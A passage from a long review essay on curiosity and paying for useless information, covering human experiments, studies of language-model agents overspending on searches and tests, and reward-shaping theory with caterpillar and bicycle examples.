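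They accepted even the high pain in nearly half of the rounds. They accepted less often as the pain increased, and more often when the two amounts were further apart or higher on average. The effect of the average is hard to explain as a wish to reduce uncertainty. A coin worth 20 or 40 points is as uncertain as one worth 50 or 70, since the gap and the odds are the same, but people were more willing to accept pain to learn the result of the coin with the higher amounts.

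People may weigh uncertainty by how much it matters to them. *The Curious U* (2025), a comparison of theories of curiosity, describes an older theory by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne in which curiosity is proportional to importance multiplied by uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy hearing about larger winnings. Bode and colleagues doubt that good news was the main attraction, because participants always won something and knew that half of the results would be the smaller amount. Their argument isn't decisive, since the savouring explanation only requires good news to please people more than bad news disappoints them.

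Boredom is a poor explanation for why people accepted the heat. Accepting it did not shorten the experiment, because people who refused had to wait just as long. Boredom might make someone welcome any sensation, even a painful one, but it would not explain why participants accepted the heat more readily when the coin was worth more.

If people buy news to relieve anxiety, making them more anxious might increase demand. Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, using similar coin tosses and an auction. Participants bid up to 5 cents for the news, and the computer drew a hidden price at random. If the bid was at least as high as the price, they got the news and paid that price. The best strategy is therefore to bid exactly what the news is worth to you, because a lower bid risks missing it at a good price and a higher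 one risks overpaying.

Before the auction, about half of the 67 participants held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched and a camera pointed at their face. The others used warm water. The ice water raised the stress hormone cortisol but did not change the bids. The researchers concluded that the dislike of not knowing is stable. The result is also consistent with people not buying the news to calm down, though stress from ice water may have little to do with unease about a lottery.

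### Pens that might give a shock

In the heat experiment, people accepted pain to get separate information. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan studied a case in which people could learn whether something was harmful only by risking the harm itself. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how 54 students in a laboratory were shown pens supposedly left over from an earlier experiment. They could click the pens to pass the time, but some gave an electric shock. Half of the students knew which ones. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, the students who did not know clicked more pens and received more shocks.

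Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* points out that boredom might explain why students clicked pens at all, but not why one group clicked more. Another possible explanation was that students who wanted to try one pen of each kind needed more clicks when the pens were unmarked. The next study therefore let each participant choose among safe, shock and uncertain pens.

| Kind of pen | Average number clicked |
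|---|---|
| Might give a shock | 4.16 |
| Certainly safe | 1.69 |
| Certain to give a shock | 1.03 |

The figure for uncertain pens was more than twice as high as for safe pens. It should have fallen between 1.03 and 1.69 if people had valued an uncertain pen only as a mixture of a safe pen and one that gives a shock. The uncertainty itself must therefore have attracted them.

Boredom could still explain the result, and *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) mentions it as a possible reason people seek out unpleasant things. Someone with nothing to do may prefer a pen that could surprise them to one that can't. The comparison between the groups rules out a simple wish for something to do, but not a wish for something unpredictable. Each uncertain pen is much like a new coin toss, which attracts both an agent that seeks surprise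 and one that seeks to learn each new fact.

The students also did not seem to benefit from finding out. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who knew what to expect. Participants clicked less and felt happier when the experimenters asked them to predict their feelings before choosing, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Many of the clicks may therefore have been impulses that people would not have endorsed on reflection, which makes the number of clicks a doubtful measure of how much they valued knowing.

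### Curiosity about magic tricks

In the lottery experiments, the news was always about the participants' own money, so it could please or disappoint them. Lau and colleagues avoided this complication by using the secrets behind magic tricks. Participants watched a trick, rated how curious they were about the secret, and then saw a wheel showing the odds of a gamble. If they accepted the gamble, they might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. In other rounds the prize was food, and participants had fasted beforehand.

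The more curious people were about a trick, the more likely they were to risk the shock. In the first experiment, with 32 participants, curiosity predicted their choices about as well as the desire for food did. To test whether curiosity made the odds look better than they were, the researchers asked 29 other people to estimate their chances before deciding. These estimates followed the odds on the wheel, and there was no evidence that curiosity distorted them.

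Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner. About half of them saw trivia questions instead of tricks. One example given by the British Psychological Society is "What is the only food that never spoils?" The striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether the prize was food or an answer.

Lau and colleagues think that curiosity works like hunger, as an urge to get something, and need not be an unpleasant state that people want to end. But they did not measure how curiosity felt, and hunger is itself unpleasant, so the resemblance does little to rule out relief as a motive. They also acknowledge that the striatum has other functions.

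These choices are good evidence against the idea that people only want good news about their winnings, but weaker evidence that the information was useless. Someone who learns how a trick works can tell friends about it or perform it, whereas the result of a 20-cent lottery is of little interest to anyone after the experiment.

### Which of two prizes to reveal

In 2019, researchers at Columbia University separated the wish to reduce uncertainty from the wish to savour a reward. In each round, a computer drew one prize from each of two lotteries, and the participant received the sum. Participants could reveal only one prize, and their choice did not change the value of either.

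Suppose one lottery pays between 130 and 290 points and the other between 260 and 340, each with five equally likely, evenly spaced prizes. The variance, a measure of spread, is 3,200 for the wide lottery and 800 for the narrow one. Once one prize is revealed, all the remaining uncertainty about the total comes from the other. Revealing the wide lottery therefore gives the most precise knowledge of the total, because it leaves a variance of 800. Someone who wants to enjoy the thought of a large prize should instead reveal the narrow one, which pays 300 on average, compared with 210 for the wide one.

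The researchers varied the averages and the spreads independently so that they could estimate what influenced each person. They also ran a version in which the lotteries took points away from an initial sum, so "better" meant a smaller average loss.

| Kind of lottery the person preferred to reveal | Gains (257 people) | Losses (140 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More uncertain, whatever its average | 17% | 21% |
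| More uncertain and better on average | 49% | 17% |
| Better on average, whatever its uncertainty | 18% | 20% |
| Less uncertain and better on average | 5% | 14% |
| More uncertain but worse on average | 5% | 17% |
| No clear preference | 5% | 11% |

About 60% of the participants in the gains version responded to both uncertainty and the average, though not all in the same direction. About one in six responded only to uncertainty, as they would if they only wanted to know their total. Pooling everyone's results would describe many of them badly. Preferences were fairly stable within individuals, in that people who responded strongly to uncertainty about gains tended to do so for losses as well.

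The researchers attribute the preference for revealing better lotteries to savouring particular prizes, even when the total is still unknown. In the losses version, people still tended to reveal the better lottery, although it now had the smaller numbers and the lower position on the screen, so attraction to large numbers can't explain the choice. The tendency was weaker than for gains, however, and was not statistically significant among those who did the losses version first.

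A mistaken sense of control could produce the same pattern. If participants thought that revealing a lottery made it count towards their pay, they would choose the one with the higher average. The researchers explained that both prizes counted and checked some participants' understanding with a quiz. They also gave 90 people a task in which the choice did determine the payoff and one lottery came with advance news. These people gave up only a few points for the news. In the original task, where revealing a prize did not affect pay, people would reveal a more uncertain lottery even when its average was much lower, so they evidently understood that they were not choosing their pay.

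### Whether the news distorts what people learn

In most of these experiments, participants knew the price of the information. Pigeons have to learn from experience how much food each option brings. A person who had to learn payoffs this way might choose the informative option because the information led them to overestimate its payoff, and not because they were willing to give up money for the information.

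*The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for this error. Participants chose between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret", waited 20 seconds, and won points half the time with either option. After choosing "Find Out Now", they saw a happy or sad face that showed whether they had won or lost. "Find Out Now" gave 40 points on average and "Keep It Secret" gave 60, which participants had to discover for themselves. A comparison group learned about two shapes that gave the same rewards but no advance information about the outcome.

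In the first experiment, with 99 people, the odds of choosing the lower-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it came with news. For example, if the comparison group chose it 30% of the time, the informative group would choose it about 43% of the time. Both groups chose the lower-paying option less often as they gained experience. When the researchers asked afterwards how much a win with each option had paid, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

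A second experiment, with 253 students, varied the payoffs and collected more estimates. News again made an option more popular when that option paid the same as the alternative or less, but unexpectedly not when it paid more. Most estimates showed no effect of the news, though some were too high for the informative option and others were too low.

Embrey and colleagues conclude that false beliefs about payoffs probably don't drive the preference. They don't rule out a small distortion, because the estimates were noisy. Many participants reported amounts they could never have seen, and the researchers excluded 18% of the estimates made during the task. The faces may also have been pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, which would give participants a reason unrelated to knowledge for choosing or avoiding the news.

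### Uses that the experimenter overlooked

Even when people can't change an outcome, they can prepare for it. In *Uncertainty and Denial*, Pierson and Goodman (2014) asked people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might gain or lose some money. They asked whether people would want to know the outcome at the start. People could do nothing about it from inside the room, but they could plan what to do afterwards. Planning takes effort, which is wasted if the event doesn't happen.

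Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, use a simplified version of this model. A person can buy the news and plan only if the event is coming, plan without knowing, or put the matter out of their mind. If p is the probability of the event, U the benefit of having planned for it, C the effort of planning, c the cost of the news and L the value of not thinking about it, then:

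Value of the news = p(U − C) − c − max(pU − C, L)

With U = 1.5, C = 0.8, c = 0.1 and L = 0.25, the model gives:

| Probability of the event | Buy the news | Plan without knowing | Don't think about it | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.03 | −0.65 | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

The news is worth most at 70% here, not at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, so we can test the planning explanation against a simple dislike of uncertainty. Events with probabilities of 1% and 99% are equally uncertain, at 0.08 bits each, but only the likely one is worth planning for. In Bari and Gershman's study of 227 people, demand for news rose with the event's probability. Pierson and Goodman found that demand for free news also rose with probability, while demand for news with a price peaked at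 an intermediate probability, as the model predicts.

But these choices were hypothetical, and people may overstate what they would actually pay. The studies' findings about bad news also conflict. Pierson and Goodman's participants wanted free news of losses more than news of gains, while Bari and Gershman's wanted news of gains more.

Bari and Gershman found that people with more bodily symptoms of anxiety, such as a hot face, were more willing to pay for news, while people who reported more anxiety-related discontent and low mood were less willing. A single anxiety score showed no relationship with willingness to pay, which may be why some earlier studies found none.

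If people use the news to plan, it is not strictly irrelevant to their decisions, because it helps them decide what to think about. This is plausible when $1,000 is at stake and the wait is an hour. It is much less so in Bennett and colleagues' lottery, where people had little to plan with 20 cents at stake and an 18-second wait. But Pierson and Goodman don't assume that people seek news in order to plan. They suggest that evolution made uncertainty uncomfortable because finding out usually helps people plan. A person could then pay for useless news just to stop feeling nervous.

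Some exploration by children and adults also seems to take account of future use. *Beyond Rewards* (Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik, 2025) starts from the finding that American children aged 3 to 8 explore uncertain options at high rates even when they lose rewards by doing so, and more than adults do. In the paper's experiments, both age groups considered the value of the information and how much time was left. An ideal reward-seeker would also explore more when it had more time to use what it learned, whereas someone who wanted only to know would have less reason to care how many choices remained.

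## Language-model agents and useless information

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as search queries, and reads the results as text. Experimenters can tell such an agent that a piece of information is useless, as they can tell a person. They can also question the agent in a copy of the conversation and then delete the copy, so the question doesn't affect the original agent.

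### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used such copies to compare how agents rated search results with what they did next. Each question required facts from two articles and came with ten paragraphs. The agent had eight actions to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool without telling the agent, so the tool returned only paragraphs about other questions. In others, the tool recovered after one to three bad results, so giving up immediately was not always right.

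A copy of the agent judged each result useful or useless. The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

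Continuing to search could still be sensible, because five bad results don't prove that the sixth will be bad. The researchers therefore asked copies of some agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered now. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of the 2,443 points where its estimates favoured answering. Unless these estimates were unreliable, the agents' reason for continuing wasn't that they expected the next search to help.

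The agents might also not have known that each search used up one of a limited number of actions, since the original prompt did not mention the limit of eight. In one variation, the prompt stated this limit and explained that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Another added a penalty of 0.05 per call, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A third included an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row. In a fourth, the software enforced this rule by making answering the only available action.

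To find out what made the agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of history at the same step:

Contrast = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, but an earlier one useful)

The contrast is positive for an agent that stops because it has accumulated useless results, and zero for one that stops at a fixed time. It is negative for an agent that answers more readily after finding something useful, and that behavior can be reasonable.

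| Model | Original prompt | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

When told the budget, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but succeeded no more often. Adding the price didn't change this. Only the larger Qwen3-32B began to stop partly because of the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price by answering almost every question, regardless of what it had found.

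Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Even with the original prompt, it was somewhat more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. The contrast was +0.12, measured from when the tool broke rather than from the model's own judgments. But on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer, it searched until its budget ran out. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate when the tool was broken from 40% to 51%.

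A habit of searching until something turns up would explain most of this. Training for search doesn't seem to remove the habit. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, still used its whole search budget on 45% of questions when the tool was broken. The habit can vary within one model, however. With a broken tool, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions in its normal mode and on 97% when it reasoned at length first, but the longer reasoning didn't make it better at distinguishing a long run of failures from a short one.

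The experiment was not designed to rule out that the agent kept searching because it enjoyed reading new paragraphs, but nothing in the results requires that motive. In a costed-information test, an agent with a habit of searching could keep paying for information without any curiosity, so payment alone is weak evidence that a language model values information for its own sake. As a control, an experimenter could charge the model for a search that always returns nothing. If the model kept buying that search, something other than the information would be driving its purchases.

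### Paying for tests that cannot help

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) came closer to a test in which information has a cost, although its subject was trust. In its scenarios, a model works with unreliable partners or other sources of help and must minimize the total cost of three decisions. In 74 scenarios there are two partners, and the model can pay to test one of them before it may have to replace one. The prompt gives all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each test was worth.

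In 17 of these scenarios, neither test could lower later costs, even if it were free. As with the 55% tip about the box, the result could change the model's beliefs but not its best decision. The table compares how often each model bought a test in these 17 scenarios with how often it chose useful information in 15 others.

| Model | Bought a useless test (of 17) | Chose the informative first step when it paid off (of 15) |
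|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 1 |

In the 15 other scenarios, the model could learn about a partner from how it divided the work. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837 but reveals only whether at least one of them worked. Relying on one adviser has an expected immediate cost of 1.860 and reveals whether that adviser was right. Accepting the extra 0.023 saves about 0.60 over the three rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the first step with the lower expected immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios.

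For seven of these scenarios, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the model could get the same kind of information by buying an audit for 0.4. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven, but never chose the informative way of working in the originals. A model that valued the information itself should choose it in both versions. Claude Sonnet 5 seems instead to favour actions that the prompt presents as checks, perhaps because checking has usually been a good idea.

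Across the 32 scenarios in which no test was worth its price, the seven models bought 108 tests, and 107 of them examined the partner that was going to stay. Information about the other partner could soon have been out of date. The models apparently gave some weight to how long the information would last, but not to whether it could affect their decision. This looks more like a mistake in instrumental reasoning than curiosity.

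GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals are hard to interpret too, because the prompt told every model to minimise cost and a curious but obedient model would also have refused. Each model played each scenario only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Nobody seems to have given a language model a close equivalent of the human lottery experiments, but models have overspent on information in other settings. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports that models sometimes pay too much for information in a decision task designed for people. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which models paid for checks that could not change their decision.

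### Questions that miss the decision

An agent can also waste questions on facts that don't matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left out facts that only a simulated operator knew. The researchers paired the facts that changed the best plan with "twins", facts of the same form that didn't. For example, one van might have to be back by 10:00, which changes the routes, and another by 10:40, which doesn't.

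Whether a fact matters is not always obvious. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend the same, so knowing it doesn't help. The true price of maltose also lowers the profit, but it changes the best blend too. Tang and colleagues therefore used a solver to work out how much an agent could lose by picking a plan without knowing a given fact. They counted a fact as a twin only if this loss was zero.

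The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. An agent that sought information regardless of its use would uncover both at similar rates, but so would an agent that sought only useful facts and was bad at recognising them. The second explanation is more likely here because the models had to produce a plan and often failed. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks when some facts were missing at the start, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts.

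Agents can also fail to use helpful information they have already found. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) describes tests in which researchers put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of tasks, agents read that a certain command would return the solution in more than 90% of attempts, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. Engländer sees this as a lack of curiosity about unexpected findings. Some agents may also have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating.

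### Records better left unread

Donghua Zhang's own experiment is about harmful information. A model reads a short story, can look at records of what happened, and may then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading a record has no side effects. Under the other, the model can no longer change any fact it has read.

In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head, which people forget to load onto the van 7 times in 10. The model can go back and load it. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head stayed behind. If the model sees in the photo that the head is still in the hall, it can no longer put the head on the van. As with Costello's match, looking is free but does harm, because it reduces the model's chance of success from 100% to 30%.

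Zhang wrote 30 stories with such a trap, and each model played each story 12 times under each condition. The table shows how often the models read the trap record.

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading can do harm | Reading can do harm, and a note under each record explains what it would fix in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
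| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% |

The first column includes some reading of useless information. When reading was harmless, the record was useful in only 8 of the 30 stories (27%). Even if Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it every time it was useful, they must also have read it in at least 20–29% of the episodes where it was useless. This is weak evidence about their motives, because reading the record carried no penalty.

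In the second column, reading the record had a real downside, and most of the models still read it often. But they didn't seem determined to see it. Zhang also tried putting a vaguer note under every record, harmful or not, saying only that reading it could make some changes impossible. The models could have worked this out from the rule, but with the note, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap in only 1–6% of episodes, while still reading the records they needed at least 95% of the time.

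In a sample of replies, the two Claude models mostly described the trap as a way to find out which change was needed. This reason is instrumental, but it leaves out the trap's downside. The replies may not reflect the models' real reasons, and Zhang did not record their hidden reasoning. Still, the stated reason is consistent with how easily the reminder changed their behaviour.

### Choosing their own goals

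In all these experiments the models had a task to complete, so curiosity could show up only as a departure from the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let the player choose the goal. On each turn of an alchemy game, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. After 144 turns there is a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players received no extra pay for learning.

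People guessed correctly 40% of the time while learning and 64% of the time on the test. Many tried possible recipes in a systematic order, and after finding the recipes they tended to rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during learning but lower on the test, because they often found one recipe that worked and kept making the same potion. An agent seeking learning progress would have moved on, since there was nothing more to learn from that potion. These two models behaved more like agents maximising successes, although nobody had told them to do that.

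Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and, like people, cycled through the potions. This could be a sign of interest in learning, but the model may also have treated learning the whole game as its task, because text about games and experiments usually implies that goal.

The models in the main comparison date from 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between GPT-5's learning and test scores. Results from the later GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as people, did not change the overall conclusions. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave differently, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

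### What models report and ask

Unlike animals, language models can also answer questionnaires. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to rate explaining code highly and gave counting to a billion low ratings. Repeated ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. In separate sessions, models had to choose between two tasks and then do one. The tasks they consistently chose had ratings 12 points higher on average than the alternatives.

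The models' reported motivation predicts their choices, but telling a model it would earn $1,000 raised both its reported motivation and its likelihood of choosing the task. The models had no way to receive or spend the money, which suggests that the ratings and choices partly reflect how people talk about paid and unpaid work. None of the tasks separated wanting to know something from liking the task, so even a reliable rating would not measure curiosity.

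The questions that models ask in conversation might be more direct evidence of curiosity. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified questions from four collections of conversations, including one in which people wrote the assistant's replies. Between 17% and 28% of the questions looked curious, for example because they asked about causes, assumptions or alternatives. Most of the rest asked for details of the task or offered to continue.

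Borah and colleagues use "curiosity" only for this observable behaviour and don't attribute an inner state to the models. Their examples, such as "What assumptions are you making?", show why. A tutor who already knows the answer could ask this to make a student think. A model's question can likewise help the person without giving the model any information it was seeking, and the model faces no penalty for asking.

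### Whether sampling counts as curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically and not out of curiosity. During use, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, and the model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next piece of text. A program can make the model's choices more random, let it try several lines of reasoning or give it notes to read. They argue that this changes how the program samples from the model or what text the model reads, but doesn't update a model of the environment.

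They set out five requirements for a curious agent. The first four define curiosity about a given subject, and the fifth applies only to agents that have to find their own subject.

| Requirement | What the agent does | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predicts how the world will respond to its actions, not just what it will write itself | Score predictions that the agent makes before it acts |
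| Update from interaction | Improves these predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't see the observations |
| Act to learn | Chooses actions partly by how much they should improve its predictions | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but not when its intrinsic signal is off |
| Retain the improvement | Keeps what it has learned when the text it learned from is gone | Accuracy survives erasing the conversation, but not erasing the agent's stored memory as well |
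| Choose what to investigate | Comes up with the questions itself | None |

Many systems that their designers call curious fail the first requirement. Some reward a model for writing text it finds improbable, which encourages varied output but doesn't involve any prediction about the world. Systems that store notes on past failures may learn from experience, but they don't choose actions to improve their predictions.

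One objection is that language models do learn during use, within the context window, which is the text they can take in at once. Their predictions can become more accurate as observations accumulate there, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two requirements. They reply that the agent still chooses its actions to complete its task, not to improve its predictions, and that it loses whatever it has learned when the text leaves the window. They think better prompting can't fix either problem.

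That last point seems too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a worse immediate result to learn about its partners in all 15 scenarios where this was worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.5 also explored widely when Ye and colleagues simply told it to. In both cases, what the agent expected to learn apparently influenced what it did, even though the learning served a later decision or an instruction. An agent's notes can also preserve findings after the original text is gone, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system with memory could in principle meet their requirements.

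The fourth requirement is also debatable as a condition for curiosity. An agent that forgot everything at midnight could still spend the day trying to find things out. Retention matters if the agent is supposed to build on its discoveries, but that is a separate question from what motivates its exploration.

The requirements are strict for older kinds of agent too. Amayuelas and colleagues say that reinforcement learning usually updates a language model between episodes, whereas curiosity has to guide the agent's actions as it chooses them. By that standard, the *Mario* agent was not curious when it explored level 3 with a frozen policy, even though it had been trained with a curiosity reward.

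Some existing systems come closer. WorldLLM, for example, keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works, revises them as it observes results, and favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues think it meets the first four requirements without changing the language model's weights. People still specify the environment that the hypotheses are about, so WorldLLM doesn't meet the fifth.

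In systems like this, a researcher can identify the part that makes predictions and the signal that guides the choice of action. In an ordinary language model, both might be somewhere inside the network, and Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has shown such a system to be curious. This is weaker than their general claim that current agents don't explore curiously, and easier to defend. Their test for acting to learn would be hard to carry out in full on such a model, because a researcher would have to find the intrinsic signal, if there is one, before switching it off.

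## What formal results say behaviour can and cannot identify

An experimenter who can't find an intrinsic signal inside an agent has to infer one from the agent's behaviour. Mathematical work on reinforcement learning shows that this inference has limits. Some curiosity bonuses don't change an ideal agent's choices, and when a bonus does, a belief or a habit can often produce the same choices.

### Bonuses that cancel out

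Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, but the agent may collect these rewards without ever reaching the goal. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each move in either direction earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move forwards, a move forwards earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Similarly, in 1998 two researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

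The paper is *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to s′ as follows:

Bonus = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. On the bicycle's road, γ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each place along the road, a move forwards still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses 3. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, as it was before the designer added anything.

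The potentials cancel over longer runs too. For three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term with the latest potential shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

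If the run stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state still adds to the agent's return, so the agent gains by finishing in a state with high potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore states the theorem for tasks that never end or that finish in a state the agent can't leave. In tasks that end, designers can remove this incentive by setting the final potential to zero.

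Even watching the agent learn can fail to reveal such a bonus. Wiewiora (2011) shows this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two learners. One receives the bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts with φ(s) added to its value estimate for every action in state s. If they have the same experiences, they revise their estimates by the same amounts and, under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, choose each action with the same probability. An observer with a full record of the training therefore could not tell a reward for reaching a place from an initial belief that the place is good.

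### Learning as planning over states of knowledge

A potential can also depend on what the agent knows. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats learning as a planning problem. Each state in this problem consists of the agent's physical situation and everything it has experienced so far, and each action changes both. A learning algorithm is a policy for this problem. The best algorithm earns the most reward on average across all the environments the agent might be in, counting whatever it loses while exploring.

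Let V*(s, h) be the value of being in situation s with experience h, and let h₀ be the agent's experience at the start. Lidayan and colleagues split this value in two:

V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀)

The part in brackets, called the value of information, is how much better off the agent is in this situation because of what it has found out. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had found out nothing. Searching an empty part of a maze adds to the value of information because it leaves the agent less to search. Watching random television adds to the agent's experience but not to the value of information.

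The main example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of holding food worth 150 per meal and is otherwise empty. Moving between the plants takes one step and gives a reward of −5. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

1. If the caterpillar stays on the weed forever, it gets 21 / 0.05 = 420.
2. If it tries the bush and finds food, it stays there and gets 150 / 0.05 = 3,000.
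3. If it tries the bush and finds nothing, it loses one meal, pays 5 to go back and eats the weed from then on. This is worth −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374.
4. Trying the bush is therefore worth 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374, or about 637, on arrival. After the cost and delay of getting there, the trip is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

The caterpillar should go, but only because it can learn what is at the bush and turn back. If it had to stay at the bush whatever it found, the trip would be worth only 280, which is no better than not going.

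Many common algorithms ignore this and choose the fixed policy that looks best on current beliefs, as if they would never learn anything more. A caterpillar using such an algorithm compares 420 with 280, stays on the weed and never finds out what the bush holds. Even if it hatched on the bush, it would undervalue its first bite there, because it would assume it was going back to the weed whatever it found. Lidayan and colleagues report that it would value that bite at 369, though their formula gives 389, and the true value is 637.

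A curiosity bonus can make up for the error. Suppose the short-sighted caterpillar gets a single reward of 150 for finding out what the bush holds. Going now looks worth 280 + 0.95 × 150, or about 422, so it sets off. It stays if it finds food and goes back if it doesn't, just as the caterpillar that planned ahead does. An observer couldn't tell from this journey whether the caterpillar was rewarded for finding out or expected to use the answer.

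Staying on the weed is also ambiguous. If γ is 0.8, staying is worth 105 and going is worth about 100.5, so even an ideal planner stays. A caterpillar that never visits the bush may be impatient, plan badly, or lack curiosity.

### Which information bonuses leave a trace

Lidayan and colleagues extend the 1999 theorem to states of knowledge. If h is the agent's experience before a step and h′ its experience afterwards, the bonus has this form:

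Bonus = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to keep the best learning algorithm the best if and only if it has this form. The potentials cancel as before, leaving only −φ(h₀), which the agent can't change because it depends only on what the agent knew at the start. For the converse, they show how to build, for any other bonus, an environment where that bonus makes the agent choose the wrong action.

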